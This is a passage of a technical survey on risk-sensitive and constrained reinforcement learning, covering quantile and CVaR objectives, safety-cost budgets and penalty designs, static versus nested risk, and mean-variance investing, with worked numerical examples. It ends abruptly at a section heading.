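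Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, note that an agent with this objective generally can't act on the environment's state alone. Earlier work solved this by tracking a quantile level that changes during the episode. In the three-step problem, suppose the agent starts out maximizing its 0.21-quantile, for which the best value is 3. After a successful first step, its chance of falling short of 3 has to stay below about 17%, so it should maximize roughly the 0.17-quantile from there. After a failed first step, it can tolerate a chance of up to 57%, so it should maximize the 0.57-quantile. The two levels average 0.21 when weighted by the 0.9 chance of success and the 0.1 chance of failure. Low quantiles depend on bad outcomes and high quantiles on good ones, so the higher level after a failure makes the agent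 bolder.

Quantiles are awkward to optimize because they can stay the same across many policies and then change abruptly. In the three-step problem, always playing steady and always taking the long shot both give a median of 3, so an agent that maximizes the median has no reason to prefer either, even though the long shot reaches 3 much less often. But if the long shot's chance of success were 0.20 instead of 0.25, always taking it would yield nothing in 51% of episodes, and the median would fall from 3 to 0. An agent that has to estimate these probabilities from experience could easily make an error that large.

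Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues therefore plan with an average of the quantiles just below the desired one, which makes the score fall gradually as the chance of success drops. If the agent takes only long shots, this smoothed score, averaged over the quantiles from 0.3 to 0.5, is 1.17 when the long shot succeeds 25% of the time, 0.10 at 21% and 0 at 20%. Before each episode, their learning algorithm picks the policy with the highest smoothed score under the most favourable probabilities consistent with its data.

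Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues measure the algorithm's performance by *regret*, the total amount by which its quantile falls short of the best possible one over all training episodes. Apart from a fixed initial amount and logarithmic factors, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. The initial amount can be very large if some policy's quantile is close to a jump. For example, always taking long shots gives a total of 0 with probability 0.42, which is only 0.08 below the median's level of 0.5. They also prove that no algorithm can always avoid this difficulty, because in some problems every algorithm's regret grows in inverse proportion to the smallest such gap.

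Exact calculation can be infeasible even when the agent has nothing to learn. Finding the quantile of one fixed policy's total reward is PP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known, even in an environment with two states and a single action. The difficulty comes from the number of possible reward totals, which stays small in cases like the three-step problem.

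## Safety limits counted over an episode

Designers often limit the total harm an agent may do in an episode, for example by capping the number of collisions. A penalty for exceeding that limit is a nonlinear function of accumulated harm, just as an objective with a reward target is a nonlinear function of accumulated reward. The agent's caution can therefore depend on how much of the limit it has already used.

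### Three ways to penalize the same harm

Suppose a delivery robot makes several trips per episode. On each trip, it can take a safe route, which earns 5 points, or a fast route, which earns 8 but adds one unit of cost with probability 0.5. The total cost should not exceed 1. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty, which can take several forms:

- A *one-off* penalty takes away 10 points if the total cost exceeds 1, no matter by how much.
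- A *per-unit-above-limit* penalty takes away 10 points for every unit after the first.
- A *linear* penalty takes away 10 points for every unit, including the first.

On the last trip, the two routes have these values, leaving out any penalty the agent has already incurred:

| Accumulated cost | Safe route | Fast route, one-off | Fast route, per unit above limit | Fast route, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
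| 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Under the one-off penalty, the agent takes the fast route when its accumulated cost is 0, the safe route at 1 and the fast route again at 2. At 2 it has already lost the 10 points and further harm brings no additional penalty, so the fast route has the higher expected reward. Choosing it is therefore not risk-seeking. Under the per-unit-above-limit penalty, another unit of cost would still lose the agent 10 points, so it stays on the safe route.

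Under the linear penalty, past cost doesn't affect which route the agent chooses, because the penalty for it is the same either way. At 10 points per unit, the agent always takes the safe route. At 4 points per unit, it would always take the fast route, which would then be worth 6 points.

In all three cases, past reward has no effect because reward enters the objective linearly. The augmented state only needs to include the accumulated cost.

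### A one-off penalty deters less when more time is left

An agent that expects to make many more trips may find a one-off penalty worth paying. Suppose it has a cost of 1 and h trips left, and the penalty is P. Taking the fast route now earns 3 extra points. Half the time it also puts the agent over the limit, which costs P but frees it to take the fast route on the other h − 1 trips, for 3 extra points each. If the agent would otherwise play safe from then on, the fast route is better when

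3 + ½ × [3(h − 1) − P] > 0, or P < 3(h + 1).

A penalty of 10 is therefore enough with one or two trips left, but not with three. In a four-trip episode, an agent that adds a unit of cost on its first trip risks the fast route again on its second. It exceeds the limit in 25% of episodes, and then takes the fast route on both remaining trips. The penalty must be above 12 to guarantee that the agent stays within the limit, and above 300 in an episode of 100 trips.

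The penalty for each unit above the limit doesn't have this problem. At 10 points per unit, the agent stays on the safe route after its first unit of cost, no matter how many trips are left.

### Average, probability and every-episode limits

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common kinds of limit. Some cap the expected total cost, some cap the probability of something unsafe happening, and some must hold in every episode ("almost surely", or with probability 1).

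These limits lead to different behaviour in the four-trip example:

| Limit | A best policy | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes with cost above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | Fast on two trips, safe on two | 26 | 1 | 25% |
| Cost above 1 in at most 10% of episodes | Fast until the first unit of cost, then usually safe | 26.8 | 1.14 | 10% |
| Cost never above 1 | Fast until the first unit of cost, then always safe | 25.6 | 0.94 | 0% |

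In the second row, "usually" is short for an odd policy. If the first trip adds a unit of cost, the agent takes the fast route on the second trip with probability 0.4. If that trip puts it over the limit, it takes the fast route for the rest of the episode, because further harm doesn't make the violation more likely.

The limit on average cost does not specify how cost is spread across episodes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes this weakness. An agent that flips a coin before each episode, and takes the fast route on either all four trips or none, also has an average cost of 1 and earns 26 points, but in 34% of episodes its cost exceeds 1.

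*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a more extreme example. An agent can repeatedly go left, gaining one point and one unit of damage each time, or go right and stop. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average must stay at or below 5, going left with probability 5/6 at every step is also optimal. Both policies earn 5 points on average, but under the second, damage exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and reaches at least 10 in about a sixth.

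*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a strict enough limit on average cost can guarantee a low probability of violation, though the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. In the delivery example, any episode that exceeds the limit has a cost of at least 2, so an average cost of 0.2 or less ensures that at most 10% of episodes exceed it. But the agent then earns only 21.2 points, compared with 26.8 with a direct 10% limit on violations.

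### Linear penalties and average limits

Expected cost adds up across steps just as expected reward does. Wachi and colleagues explain that this is why limits on average cost suit *Lagrangian* methods, which subtract λ points from the reward for every unit of cost and adjust λ during training. Other methods keep λ fixed, such as PPOCost, described in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

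An agent with a limit on its expected cost can achieve the best possible result without tracking its accumulated cost. The averaging argument from the earlier proof about histories converts any policy that uses the past into a state-only policy with the same expected reward and expected cost.

Finding the right λ can still be hard. In the delivery example, if λ is above 6, the agent never takes the fast route, so it earns 20 points and incurs no cost. If λ is below 6, it always takes the fast route and earns 32 points, but its cost exceeds 1 in 69% of episodes. Taking two fast trips is optimal only when λ is exactly 6, where every other policy does equally well. An algorithm that adjusts λ can therefore alternate between policies that are too cautious and policies that are too risky.

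### Which penalty enforces which limit

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove that several penalties on accumulated cost correspond to different limits:

- If every episode over the limit receives the same total penalty, the best policy is also optimal under some limit on the probability of violation.
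- If the penalty is proportional to the excess, the best policy is also optimal under some limit on the average excess. (Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint, but its threshold is the fixed cost limit, not the cut-off for a given fraction of episodes.)
- If the penalty is infinite, the limit holds in every episode, provided that some policy can achieve this.

The first result follows from the objective. If another policy earned more reward without violating the limit more often, it would also score higher after subtracting the penalty, so the original policy would not be the best. In the four-trip example, a one-off penalty of 10 corresponds to allowing violations in 25% of episodes. At a penalty of 12, the agent is indifferent between never violating the limit and violating it in 25% of episodes, and the policy for a 10% allowance is a mixture of the two.

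Jiang and colleagues' main algorithm uses a penalty with both a jump and a slope. When an episode exceeds the limit, the agent loses λ points for every unit of cost since the start, and another λ for each later unit. If λ is 4, the second unit of cost in the delivery example takes away 8 points and the third takes away 4. On the last trip, the fast route is then worth 4 points if the cost so far is 1 and 6 points if it is 2, so the agent becomes less careful after a violation even though further harm is still penalized. A λ above 6 prevents this.

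They tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid where the shortest path to the goal ran through pits, each with a cost between 1 and 1.5. The average cost could not exceed 2. Their two algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 training episodes. A competing method earned more reward, but its cost was more than twice the limit. To keep the agent from becoming needlessly cautious, the algorithms lowered λ by 5% whenever every recent episode stayed below the limit.

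### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Instead of the cost so far, the state can contain the budget that remains. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) does this for agents that may suffer at most M units of damage per episode. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned the idea into a wrapper that works with many existing learning algorithms. (The name comes from "safety augmented".)

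The wrapper starts with the full budget d and subtracts each safety cost as it arrives, adjusting for discounting as with the stock. As long as the budget isn't negative, the agent incurs its ordinary task cost, which measures how badly it is doing the task. Once the budget is negative, it incurs a constant n at every step instead. With an infinite n, any policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice n has to be finite, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite version as n grows.

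They tested trained policies on 100 episodes for each of five training runs. In a pendulum swing-up task with a safety budget of 30, each of three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every episode when combined with the wrapper, while their Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some episodes. In a harder navigation task with a budget of 20, a few episodes exceeded the budget even with the wrapper, and average task performance was worse than with the Lagrangian method.

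When the remaining budget was removed from the state, the agent with a double pendulum left much of its budget unused and did the task considerably worse, while the agent with a single pendulum did almost as well as before. Sootla and colleagues explain that the single-pendulum episodes all started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was similar across episodes.

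Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with very high safety costs, but raising it further to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again. The researchers attribute this increase to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1.

Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla et al., 2022) presents its successor, Simmer, which starts training with a small budget and gradually increases it. On robot navigation benchmarks, Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Adding Simmer to a Lagrangian method generally lowered safety costs during training and kept rewards similar, but an early burst of violations remained.

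Sootla and colleagues also found that adding the remaining budget to the state helped agents with only an average limit. On the pendulum, an ordinary Lagrangian method struggled to converge, while the version with the budget in its state almost never exceeded the average limit. The best policy under an average limit doesn't need the budget, but they suggest that including it makes learning easier because the agent can observe throughout the episode how close it is to a violation.

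More recent work applies the idea to other settings. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) trains agents from recorded data and works out which states are safe for each remaining budget. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tracks a budget for harmful content while a language model writes a response. Its system, InferenceGuard, searches over possible continuations without retraining the model. It produced safe responses 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% of the time with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The theoretical guarantee of safety with probability 1 applies to an ideal policy under an infinite penalty, but InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty and a limited search.

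### What happens after the budget runs out

A one-off penalty leaves later rewards in place after a violation, so the delivery robot returns to the fast route. Sauté RL instead replaces the task cost with n at every later step. In an episode of fixed length, this makes all later actions equally good, so the agent has no reason to avoid further harm or to do its task. If the agent can end the episode early, the best policy is to do so as soon as possible, even by a dangerous route, because each extra step adds n to the total cost.

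The experiments don't show whether trained agents behave this way. Sootla and colleagues report total safety and task costs per episode for Sauté RL, and rewards, costs and numbers of violations for Simmer. Jiang and colleagues report average rewards and costs. If an episode ends with a cost of 45 against a budget of 30, the agent could have made one bad mistake and then acted carefully, or it could have lost all caution after the budget ran out. Telling these apart would require comparing the agent's actions in similar states before and after it exceeded the budget.

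Some systems do not rely on the agent's incentives. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes a guard for agents that defend computer networks. Once the budget for a cost is used up, the guard blocks any action that it estimates would add to that cost, but the action that uses up the budget can still exceed it. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) rules out actions that would exceed the remaining budget, which works because the cost of each action is known in advance and doing nothing always has no cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget and time into a maximum cost for each step.

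A penalty can also keep the agent careful after a violation. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study agents that operate indefinitely and must keep their long-run average cost within a limit. Their penalty depends on the accumulated violation x, which falls when the agent does better than the limit requires. The penalty is zero for x up to 0, grows with the square of x up to a chosen point W, and rises linearly after that. An agent with a surplus can therefore use it up without penalty. Once x exceeds 0, the agent becomes more careful as x grows, until x reaches W and the added penalty for each further unit of violation stops increasing.

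In the delivery example, let x be the cost above the limit of 1, with W = 2 and a final slope of 10. The first unit above the limit takes away 2.5 points, the second 7.5, and each later one 10. On the last trip, the agent takes the fast route if its cost so far is 0 or 1 and the safe route if it is 2 or more, so it tolerates a small violation but not a large one. In a simulation of 32,000 steps, repeated ten times, violations accumulated more and more slowly with Yu and colleagues' algorithm, but at a constant rate with two of the competing algorithms.

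The right penalty depends on the harm. A one-off penalty makes sense if the first violation does all the damage, as when a company loses its licence, but it has to be large enough for the length of the episode. If harm keeps adding up, a penalty for each unit above the limit gives the agent a reason to stop, though two excess units in one episode bring the same total penalty as one in each of two episodes. A linear penalty needs no memory of past harm and works with ordinary algorithms, but it also penalizes harm the designer was willing to allow. At 10 points per unit, the delivery robot never takes the fast route and earns 20 points over four trips, although it could earn 25.6 without ever exceeding the limit.

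## Fixing the objective at the start or re-applying it at each step

The CVaR agents described so far apply CVaR to the whole episode's total reward at the start and then keep to their plan. A designer could instead have the agent re-apply CVaR at every step to the reward still to come, so that it ignores the reward it has already collected.

### Static and nested risk

A *risk measure*, written ρ here, summarizes a random amount in one number, as CVaR does. A *static* objective applies ρ once, to the episode's total:

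ρ(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …).

A *nested* objective, also called iterated or dynamic, applies it at every step:

ρ(r_1 + ρ(r_2 + ρ(r_3 + …))).

To calculate the nested version, the agent scores the last step first, treats that score as a certain reward, and works backwards.

In the two-step problem from Wang and colleagues, the static plan with the highest CVaR (the average return over the worst quarter of episodes) gambles after a first reward of 0 and plays safe after a 1. Its CVaR is 0.75. A nested agent evaluates the second choice on its own. The worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the gamble scores 0 and the safe option scores 0.5. The agent therefore takes the certain 0.5 whatever the first reward was, and its CVaR over whole episodes is only 0.5.

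Other risk measures share CVaR's indifference to the past. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, report a consensus that risk measures should be *translation invariant*, meaning that adding a certain amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score. Reward already collected is certain, so under a nested objective it adds the same amount to every option's score, and the agent can't gamble to catch up or become cautious to protect a lead.

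Wang and colleagues note that nested risk can be either too cautious or too bold, and the two-step problem shows both. When risk is measured over the worst quarter of outcomes, the nested agent rejects the gamble even after a 0, when it should take it. When risk is measured over the worst half, the gamble scores 0.75, so the nested agent always takes it, even after a 1, when the static plan takes the safe option. Always gambling averages 1 over the worst half of episodes, compared with 1.125 for the static plan.

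The gap can grow with more steps. Suppose the agent faces the second choice ten times in a row. If it always gambles, it averages 8.5 points over the worst quarter of episodes, compared with 5 if it always plays safe. The nested agent still plays safe every time.

### Time consistency

Coache and Jaimungal define *time consistency* roughly as follows. If two plans bring the same rewards up to some later time, and one is at least as good as the other from then on whatever has happened, then that plan must also be at least as good at the start.

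Nested objectives meet this condition by construction, but static CVaR doesn't. At the second step of the two-step problem, the safe option has the better worst quarter of outcomes after either first reward, yet the plan that gambles after a 0 is better when judged from the start. Someone who took over after a 0 and cared about the worst quarter of outcomes from there would abandon the plan and take the safe option.

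An agent with a fixed expected-utility objective never has a reason to revise its plan, as long as it keeps counting the reward it has already collected. The plan's expected utility at the start is an average of its expected utilities after each possible first step, so improving the plan after any of those steps would also improve the plan as a whole.

The CVaR plan is consistent in the same way as long as the agent keeps its original threshold of 1.5 points. But if it chose a new threshold after receiving 0 points, to maximize the CVaR of its remaining reward, it would pick 0.5 and play safe.

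Some popular algorithms re-apply the risk measure at each step. According to Wang and colleagues, these algorithms estimate the distribution of reward from the current step onward and pick the action with the best risk score. Training can then fail to converge, because the resulting values don't satisfy any consistent recursion.

### Tracking a risk level instead of accumulated reward

A CVaR agent can also track its level, the fraction of the worst remaining outcomes it should consider. In the two-step problem, the worst quarter of episodes can all come from the half that start with a 0, making up half of those episodes and none of the episodes that start with a 1. So after a 0 the agent should consider the worst half of what can follow, where the gamble averages 0.75, and it gambles. After a 1 its level is zero, so it considers only the worst possible outcome and plays safe. The two levels,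 1/2 and 0, average to the original 1/4.

A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can cover it with a fixed grid, whereas accumulated reward can be any size. In 2015, Chow and colleagues used this idea in a planning method meant to find the best policy for every starting risk level at once. Hau and colleagues found in 2023 that the method can return the wrong policy, and Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

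The method scores a policy at the levels that give it the lowest score. This score equals the true CVaR if the policy's actions don't depend on the level, but it can be too high if they do. A small example that is not in the paper shows this overestimate. An agent tries to maximize its average reward over the worst half of episodes. Half the time it receives 1 point and stops. Otherwise it chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and a 3/4 chance of 1.5.

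- If it plays safe, the worst half of episodes all bring 0.5, so its CVaR is 0.5.
- If it gambles, the worst half consists of 0s (an eighth of all episodes) and 1s (three-eighths), so its CVaR is 0.75.

The method gives a score of 0.8125, which no policy can achieve. To find the true scores, it would have to set the level at the choice to 1 for playing safe and to 1/4 for gambling. But it assumes that the agent gambles at any level above 3/8 and plays safe at any level below, so it finds neither score. The lowest score left is at 3/8, where the two options tie. If the agent breaks the tie by playing safe, it gets 0.5.

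Godbout and Durand prove that, for deterministic policies, the method's value is never below the true CVaR. They also prove that in some problems no single policy based on the state and the risk level is best for every starting level. In their example, agents that start with risk levels of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 all reach the same state with a level of 1/2, but each should take a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

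With a quantile objective, an agent can set its risk level according to the reward it has already collected. In a procedure that Luo and Delage describe, the agent starts with the quantile value it can achieve and subtracts each reward as it arrives. It then looks up the risk level at which the quantile value of the new state equals the remainder.

### Mean-variance investing

An investor with a *mean-variance* objective wants a given average final wealth, m, with as little variance as possible. Variance depends on the average over all episodes, so this isn't an expected-utility objective. Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, use a standard method that turns it into one. For a suitable constant K, the investor minimizes

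E[(final wealth − K)²].

With K fixed, this is a quadratic utility like the earlier −(30 − w)², so the investor becomes more cautious as wealth rises towards K.

Suppose the investor has wealth x and can hold cash or a stock with expected return μ and volatility σ, while cash earns r. Holding u dollars of stock for a short time changes the expected squared gap to K at a rate of

u²σ² − 2u(μ − r)(K − x).

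The first term comes from the stock's risk, and the second from its expected gain. The sum is smallest at

u = (μ − r)/σ² × (K − x).

The same u is still best with more time left, because under the best plan the remaining time only multiplies the squared gap by a constant. The investor's holding is therefore proportional to the gap and grows after losses.

The starting wealth x_0 and the required average m determine K. Over T years, with q = ((μ − r)/σ)² × T,

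K = (m e^q − x_0) / (e^q − 1).

For example, an investor has $100 and wants to have $110 on average after a year. Cash earns nothing, and the stock has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%. Then K is about $168, and the investor borrows to hold $135 of stock. The holding rises to $155 if wealth falls to $90, and the holding falls to $115 if wealth rises to $110. The investor holds two more dollars of stock for each dollar lost. This is not risk-seeking, because the stock earns more on average than cash.

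If wealth rose above K, the formula would turn negative and the investor would bet against the stock. The investor would be taking a gamble that lowers expected wealth after a gain, because the squared gap penalizes having too much money as well as too little. Wealth never reaches K with continuous trading and smooth prices, but it can with trades at fixed intervals. *Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-time Cone Constrained Markets* (2014) finds that the rest of the plan can be inefficient beyond a certain level of wealth, and that moving everything into the riskless asset avoids this.

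An investor who solves the problem again later gets a different K. *Bellman type strategy for the continuous time mean-variance model* (2020) states that the optimal committed strategy "changes along with initial time". *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) notes that the original plan would stay optimal if the investor's trade-off between mean and variance changed with wealth in a particular way.

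An investor who expects to recalculate and can't commit might look for an *equilibrium* strategy. *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* (2020) defines this as a plan the investor never gains by changing for a moment if they follow it afterwards. If the investor maximizes the mean minus a fixed multiple of the variance, and returns are independent over time, current wealth doesn't affect the choice at the last step, because it shifts the mean of every option equally without changing the variance. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier step, so the equilibrium investor holds the same dollar amount of stock after gains as after losses.

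### Trained mean-variance investors

Wang and Zhou trained a reinforcement-learning version, EMV, in 28 simulated markets with different expected returns and volatilities. Each episode covered a year of daily trading, with a starting wealth of 1 and a target average final wealth of 1.4. The algorithm adjusts its policy over 20,000 episodes, rather than estimating the stock's return and volatility separately and then solving for the best plan. After every ten episodes, it lowers K if average final wealth was above 1.4 and raises K if the average was below.

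In all 28 markets, EMV had a higher *Sharpe ratio* (here, the average gain divided by its standard deviation) than a method that estimates the market from recent prices. On the same measure, it beat DDPG, a standard neural-network algorithm, in 23 markets. EMV trained in under 10 seconds, while DDPG took about three hours. In a market with a 30% expected return and 20% volatility, EMV's average final wealth was 1.345, slightly below the goal.

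Wang and Zhou built the pattern of holding more stock after losses into EMV. Its average holding is always a multiple of K − x, and training sets only the size of the multiple, the value of K and the amount of random exploration. Wang and Zhou fixed the sign of the multiple in advance, assuming that the stock earns more than cash. *Reinforcement learning for constrained stochastic linear–quadratic control in continuous time* (2026) notes that the proof of convergence to the best policy also relies on a particular starting form.

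DDPG could have learned a different pattern, but Wang and Zhou gave its network x − K as an input because they knew the best policy depends on it. They report its final wealth but not how its holdings changed after losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether it learned to take more risk when it was behind.

Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, developed a newer algorithm that learns a separate multiple for each stock. They prove that it converges to the best policy in a standard model of stock prices. They then tested it on real prices from 2000 to 2020, in 100 experiments with ten randomly chosen stocks each. It earned 12.2% a year, compared with 10.3% for holding the ten stocks in equal amounts. A method that first estimated the market and then calculated the dynamic mean-variance plan lost 6.8% a year on average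 and went bankrupt in 39% of experiments. (All the stocks came from companies that stayed listed from 1990 to 2020, which probably raised the returns of every method that picked from them.)

The method again sets holdings in proportion to the gap, and the test gave the investor little chance to catch up. The investor traded once a month and planned one month ahead, with a target gain of 1.17% each time. If each month's starting wealth is counted as 1, as this target suggests, the investor never has an earlier loss to recover. Its total holdings averaged 102% of wealth and never exceeded 124%. A later paper, *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026), extends the approach to investors who can't bet against stocks.

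Some evidence suggests that an agent can learn to respond to past reward under a mean-variance objective, but it comes only from a tiny problem. If the objective is the mean minus the variance, the best plan in the two-step problem is again to gamble after a reward of 0 and play safe after a reward of 1. This plan scores 1.07, while the best policy that depends only on the state scores 0.95. Wang and colleagues trained two algorithms that could see the accumulated reward but had no built-in formula for using it, and these algorithms scored 1.07 and 1.06.

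### What counts as one episode

Huang and colleagues chose a one-month horizon so that the rival methods would have enough data for their estimates. But the choice of episode also affects how an investor responds to losses. The next table returns to the investor who starts with $100 and shows how much stock they would hold halfway through the year under four rules:

| Rule | Stock held with $90 | Stock held with $110 |
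|---|---|---|
| Keep the original plan | $155 | $115 |
| Start a new one-year episode, aiming for another 10% | $122 | $149 |
| Recalculate to average $110 by the original date | $520 | $0 |
| Follow an equilibrium strategy that began with $135 of stock | $135 | $135 |

The original plan holds more stock after a loss than after a gain. An investor who starts a new episode does the opposite, because they aim for a 10% return on their current wealth and always hold 135% of it in stock. Recalculating for the original date makes the difference in the original plan larger, since an investor with $90 has only six months to gain $20 on average, while one with $110 doesn't need to take any risk.

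Whether the objective is fixed at the start or re-applied matters just as much when the agent is trying to reach a target. Suppose the earlier task with the steady action and the long shot lasts six steps instead of three, and the agent has 1 point after the first three. If the target is 6 points for the whole task, the agent needs 5 more. It should take the long shot, which has a 26% chance of success, compared with 21% for the steady action. If a new episode begins after the third step instead, with a target of 3 points, the agent should take the steady action.

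Splitting a task into one-step episodes can eliminate the difference between static and nested risk. An agent that faces the two-step problem's second choice ten times, and treats each as its own episode, chooses the safe option every time, as the nested agent does.

Without discounting, starting a new episode doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximizes expected total reward or expected exponential utility, as long as resetting its total changes nothing else about the task. If rewards are discounted, a new episode also restarts the discounting, so an agent with exponential utility that had become less cautious over time returns to its original caution.

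### Choosing between them

Wang and colleagues argue that static risk is easier to interpret. Anyone can check a CVaR by running many episodes and averaging the worst quarter. A nested score is harder to relate to actual results. An agent that always gambles in the ten-choice example has a nested score of 0, but it ends with a total of 0 only if all ten gambles fail, which happens about once in a million episodes.

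A static plan also does better when judged from the start, provided the agent keeps to it. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimisation* (2019) suggests that an agreement with creditors could hold an investor to a plan. The designer of an artificial agent can often hold it to a plan by fixing its policy before the episode begins.

Committing to a plan at the start can leave an investor worse off later. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) compares a committed plan that maximizes median final wealth with an equilibrium strategy. The committed plan has the higher median at the start, but at any later time when wealth is very low or very high, its median from then on is lower. An investor who could withdraw their money at that point would have a reason to do so.

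*Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) finds that equilibrium strategies tend to take less risk than committed plans over long horizons. Over short horizons, they take noticeably more when the objective is based on a quantile of losses.

Nested risk is practical because ordinary backward planning works and the policy doesn't need to track accumulated reward. Coache and Jaimungal also object that a static measure ignores how a total builds up over time, while a dynamic one lets the agent reassess its risk as new information arrives. They used nested objectives to train neural networks to trade, hedge financial options and steer a robot around obstacles. Nested risk suits an agent whose risk someone will review at every step, because each gamble can be justified without referring to a threshold chosen long before. But it can't express a goal for the whole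 episode, such as finishing with enough money to repay a debt.

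## Trained agents that are given their running total

To test whether a trained agent takes risks because of its past luck, an experimenter has to keep the state and time fixed and change only the accumulated reward. The agent must also choose between a safe option and a gamble with a lower expected reward. If it gambles at one total and takes the safe option at another, its past reward determines whether it is risk-seeking.

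Weaker tests can mislead. If the gamble has a higher mean than the safe option, an agent that switches to it may only have become less cautious. If the experimenter records only final returns, a wide spread could come from an agent that gambles regardless of its total.

When a network receives the running total as an input, the experimenter can enter a different number instead of waiting for luck to change it. If the network has no other record of the past, its output is the same whether the total came from luck or from the experimenter. But the number should be one that came up often enough in training at that state, because otherwise the response may be arbitrary.

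### Training on the two-step problem

The two-step problem from Wang and colleagues meets most of these conditions. A coin flip sets the first reward, and the agent always makes its second choice in the same state with one step left. The only policy that scores 0.75 gambles after a 0 and takes the safe option after a 1, so an agent with that score must be basing its second choice on the first reward.

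Three algorithms reached this score with neural networks: REINFORCE and two forms of PPO. REINFORCE makes an action more likely when good results follow it. PPO, a popular method, also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. Wang and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, and all three tended to spend a while at a state-only policy before they found the best one.

These algorithms don't steer the agent toward unfamiliar situations. The training method therefore starts episodes with thresholds drawn at random from the possible totals, so the agent practises with many different amounts still to collect. The method then picks the threshold with the best estimated score.

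Wang and colleagues also trained agents that store a separate entry for each situation instead of using a neural network. One method favours actions whose value is still uncertain, and the other adjusts its policy gradually. The next table gives their average scores over ten runs:

| Objective | Uncertainty-seeking method | Gradual method | Best state-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
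| CVaR, worst half | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −1 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The last two rows are certainty equivalents. The exponential utilities serve as a control because past reward shouldn't matter under them. Agents that could see their past reward did no better than the best state-only policy under these utilities, but seeing it helped under the other three objectives.

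So a trained agent can learn to respond to luck within an episode. But the experiment doesn't test for risk-seeking, because the gamble has a higher mean reward than the safe option.

### How DηN works

Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN (pronounced "din") for larger problems by modifying an algorithm called QR-DQN. QR-DQN is a version of DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from images of the screen. DQN uses a network to estimate the average future return for each action. QR-DQN's network estimates the full distribution of returns for each action, as a list of quantiles, but the algorithm still picks the action with the highest average.

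DηN makes two changes. First, the network receives the stock, the rescaled running total, as well as the image. A small layer converts the stock into a list of numbers and adds them to the network's summary of the image. Second, the agent chooses actions by utility:

1. For each action, add the current stock to every quantile of the estimated future return.
2. Apply the utility function f to each result.
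3. Average the results, and take the action with the highest average.

Suppose the network estimates four equally likely returns for each action. The safe action gives 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the gamble gives 0, 0, 0 and 3. Let f count only points above zero, as in the optimistic CVaR. With a stock of −2, the safe action always ends at −1, which scores 0, while the gamble ends at 1 a quarter of the time, which scores 0.25 on average. The agent therefore gambles. With a stock of 0, the safe action scores 1 and the gamble 0.75, so the agent plays safe. QR-DQN would pick the safe action both times. (In a longer problem, the estimated returns also depend on the stock, because it affects the agent's later choices.)

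DηN uses the same rule in training. After each recorded step, it selects the next action with the highest utility given the new stock. It then moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted returns it predicts for that action.

If several actions have equal utility, DηN picks one at random. Ties are common when f is flat over a range of totals, as it is for CVaR. They are rare for ordinary DQN, because its estimates of average return are noisy and almost never exactly equal.

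In the gridworld experiments, each training episode began with a stock drawn at random between −10 and 10, which Ávila Pires and colleagues describe as essential. If every episode started from the same stock, the agent would practice only with the stocks it could reach from there and have little basis for choosing actions at any other. With random starts, one trained network can follow many different instructions.

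### Producing a requested return

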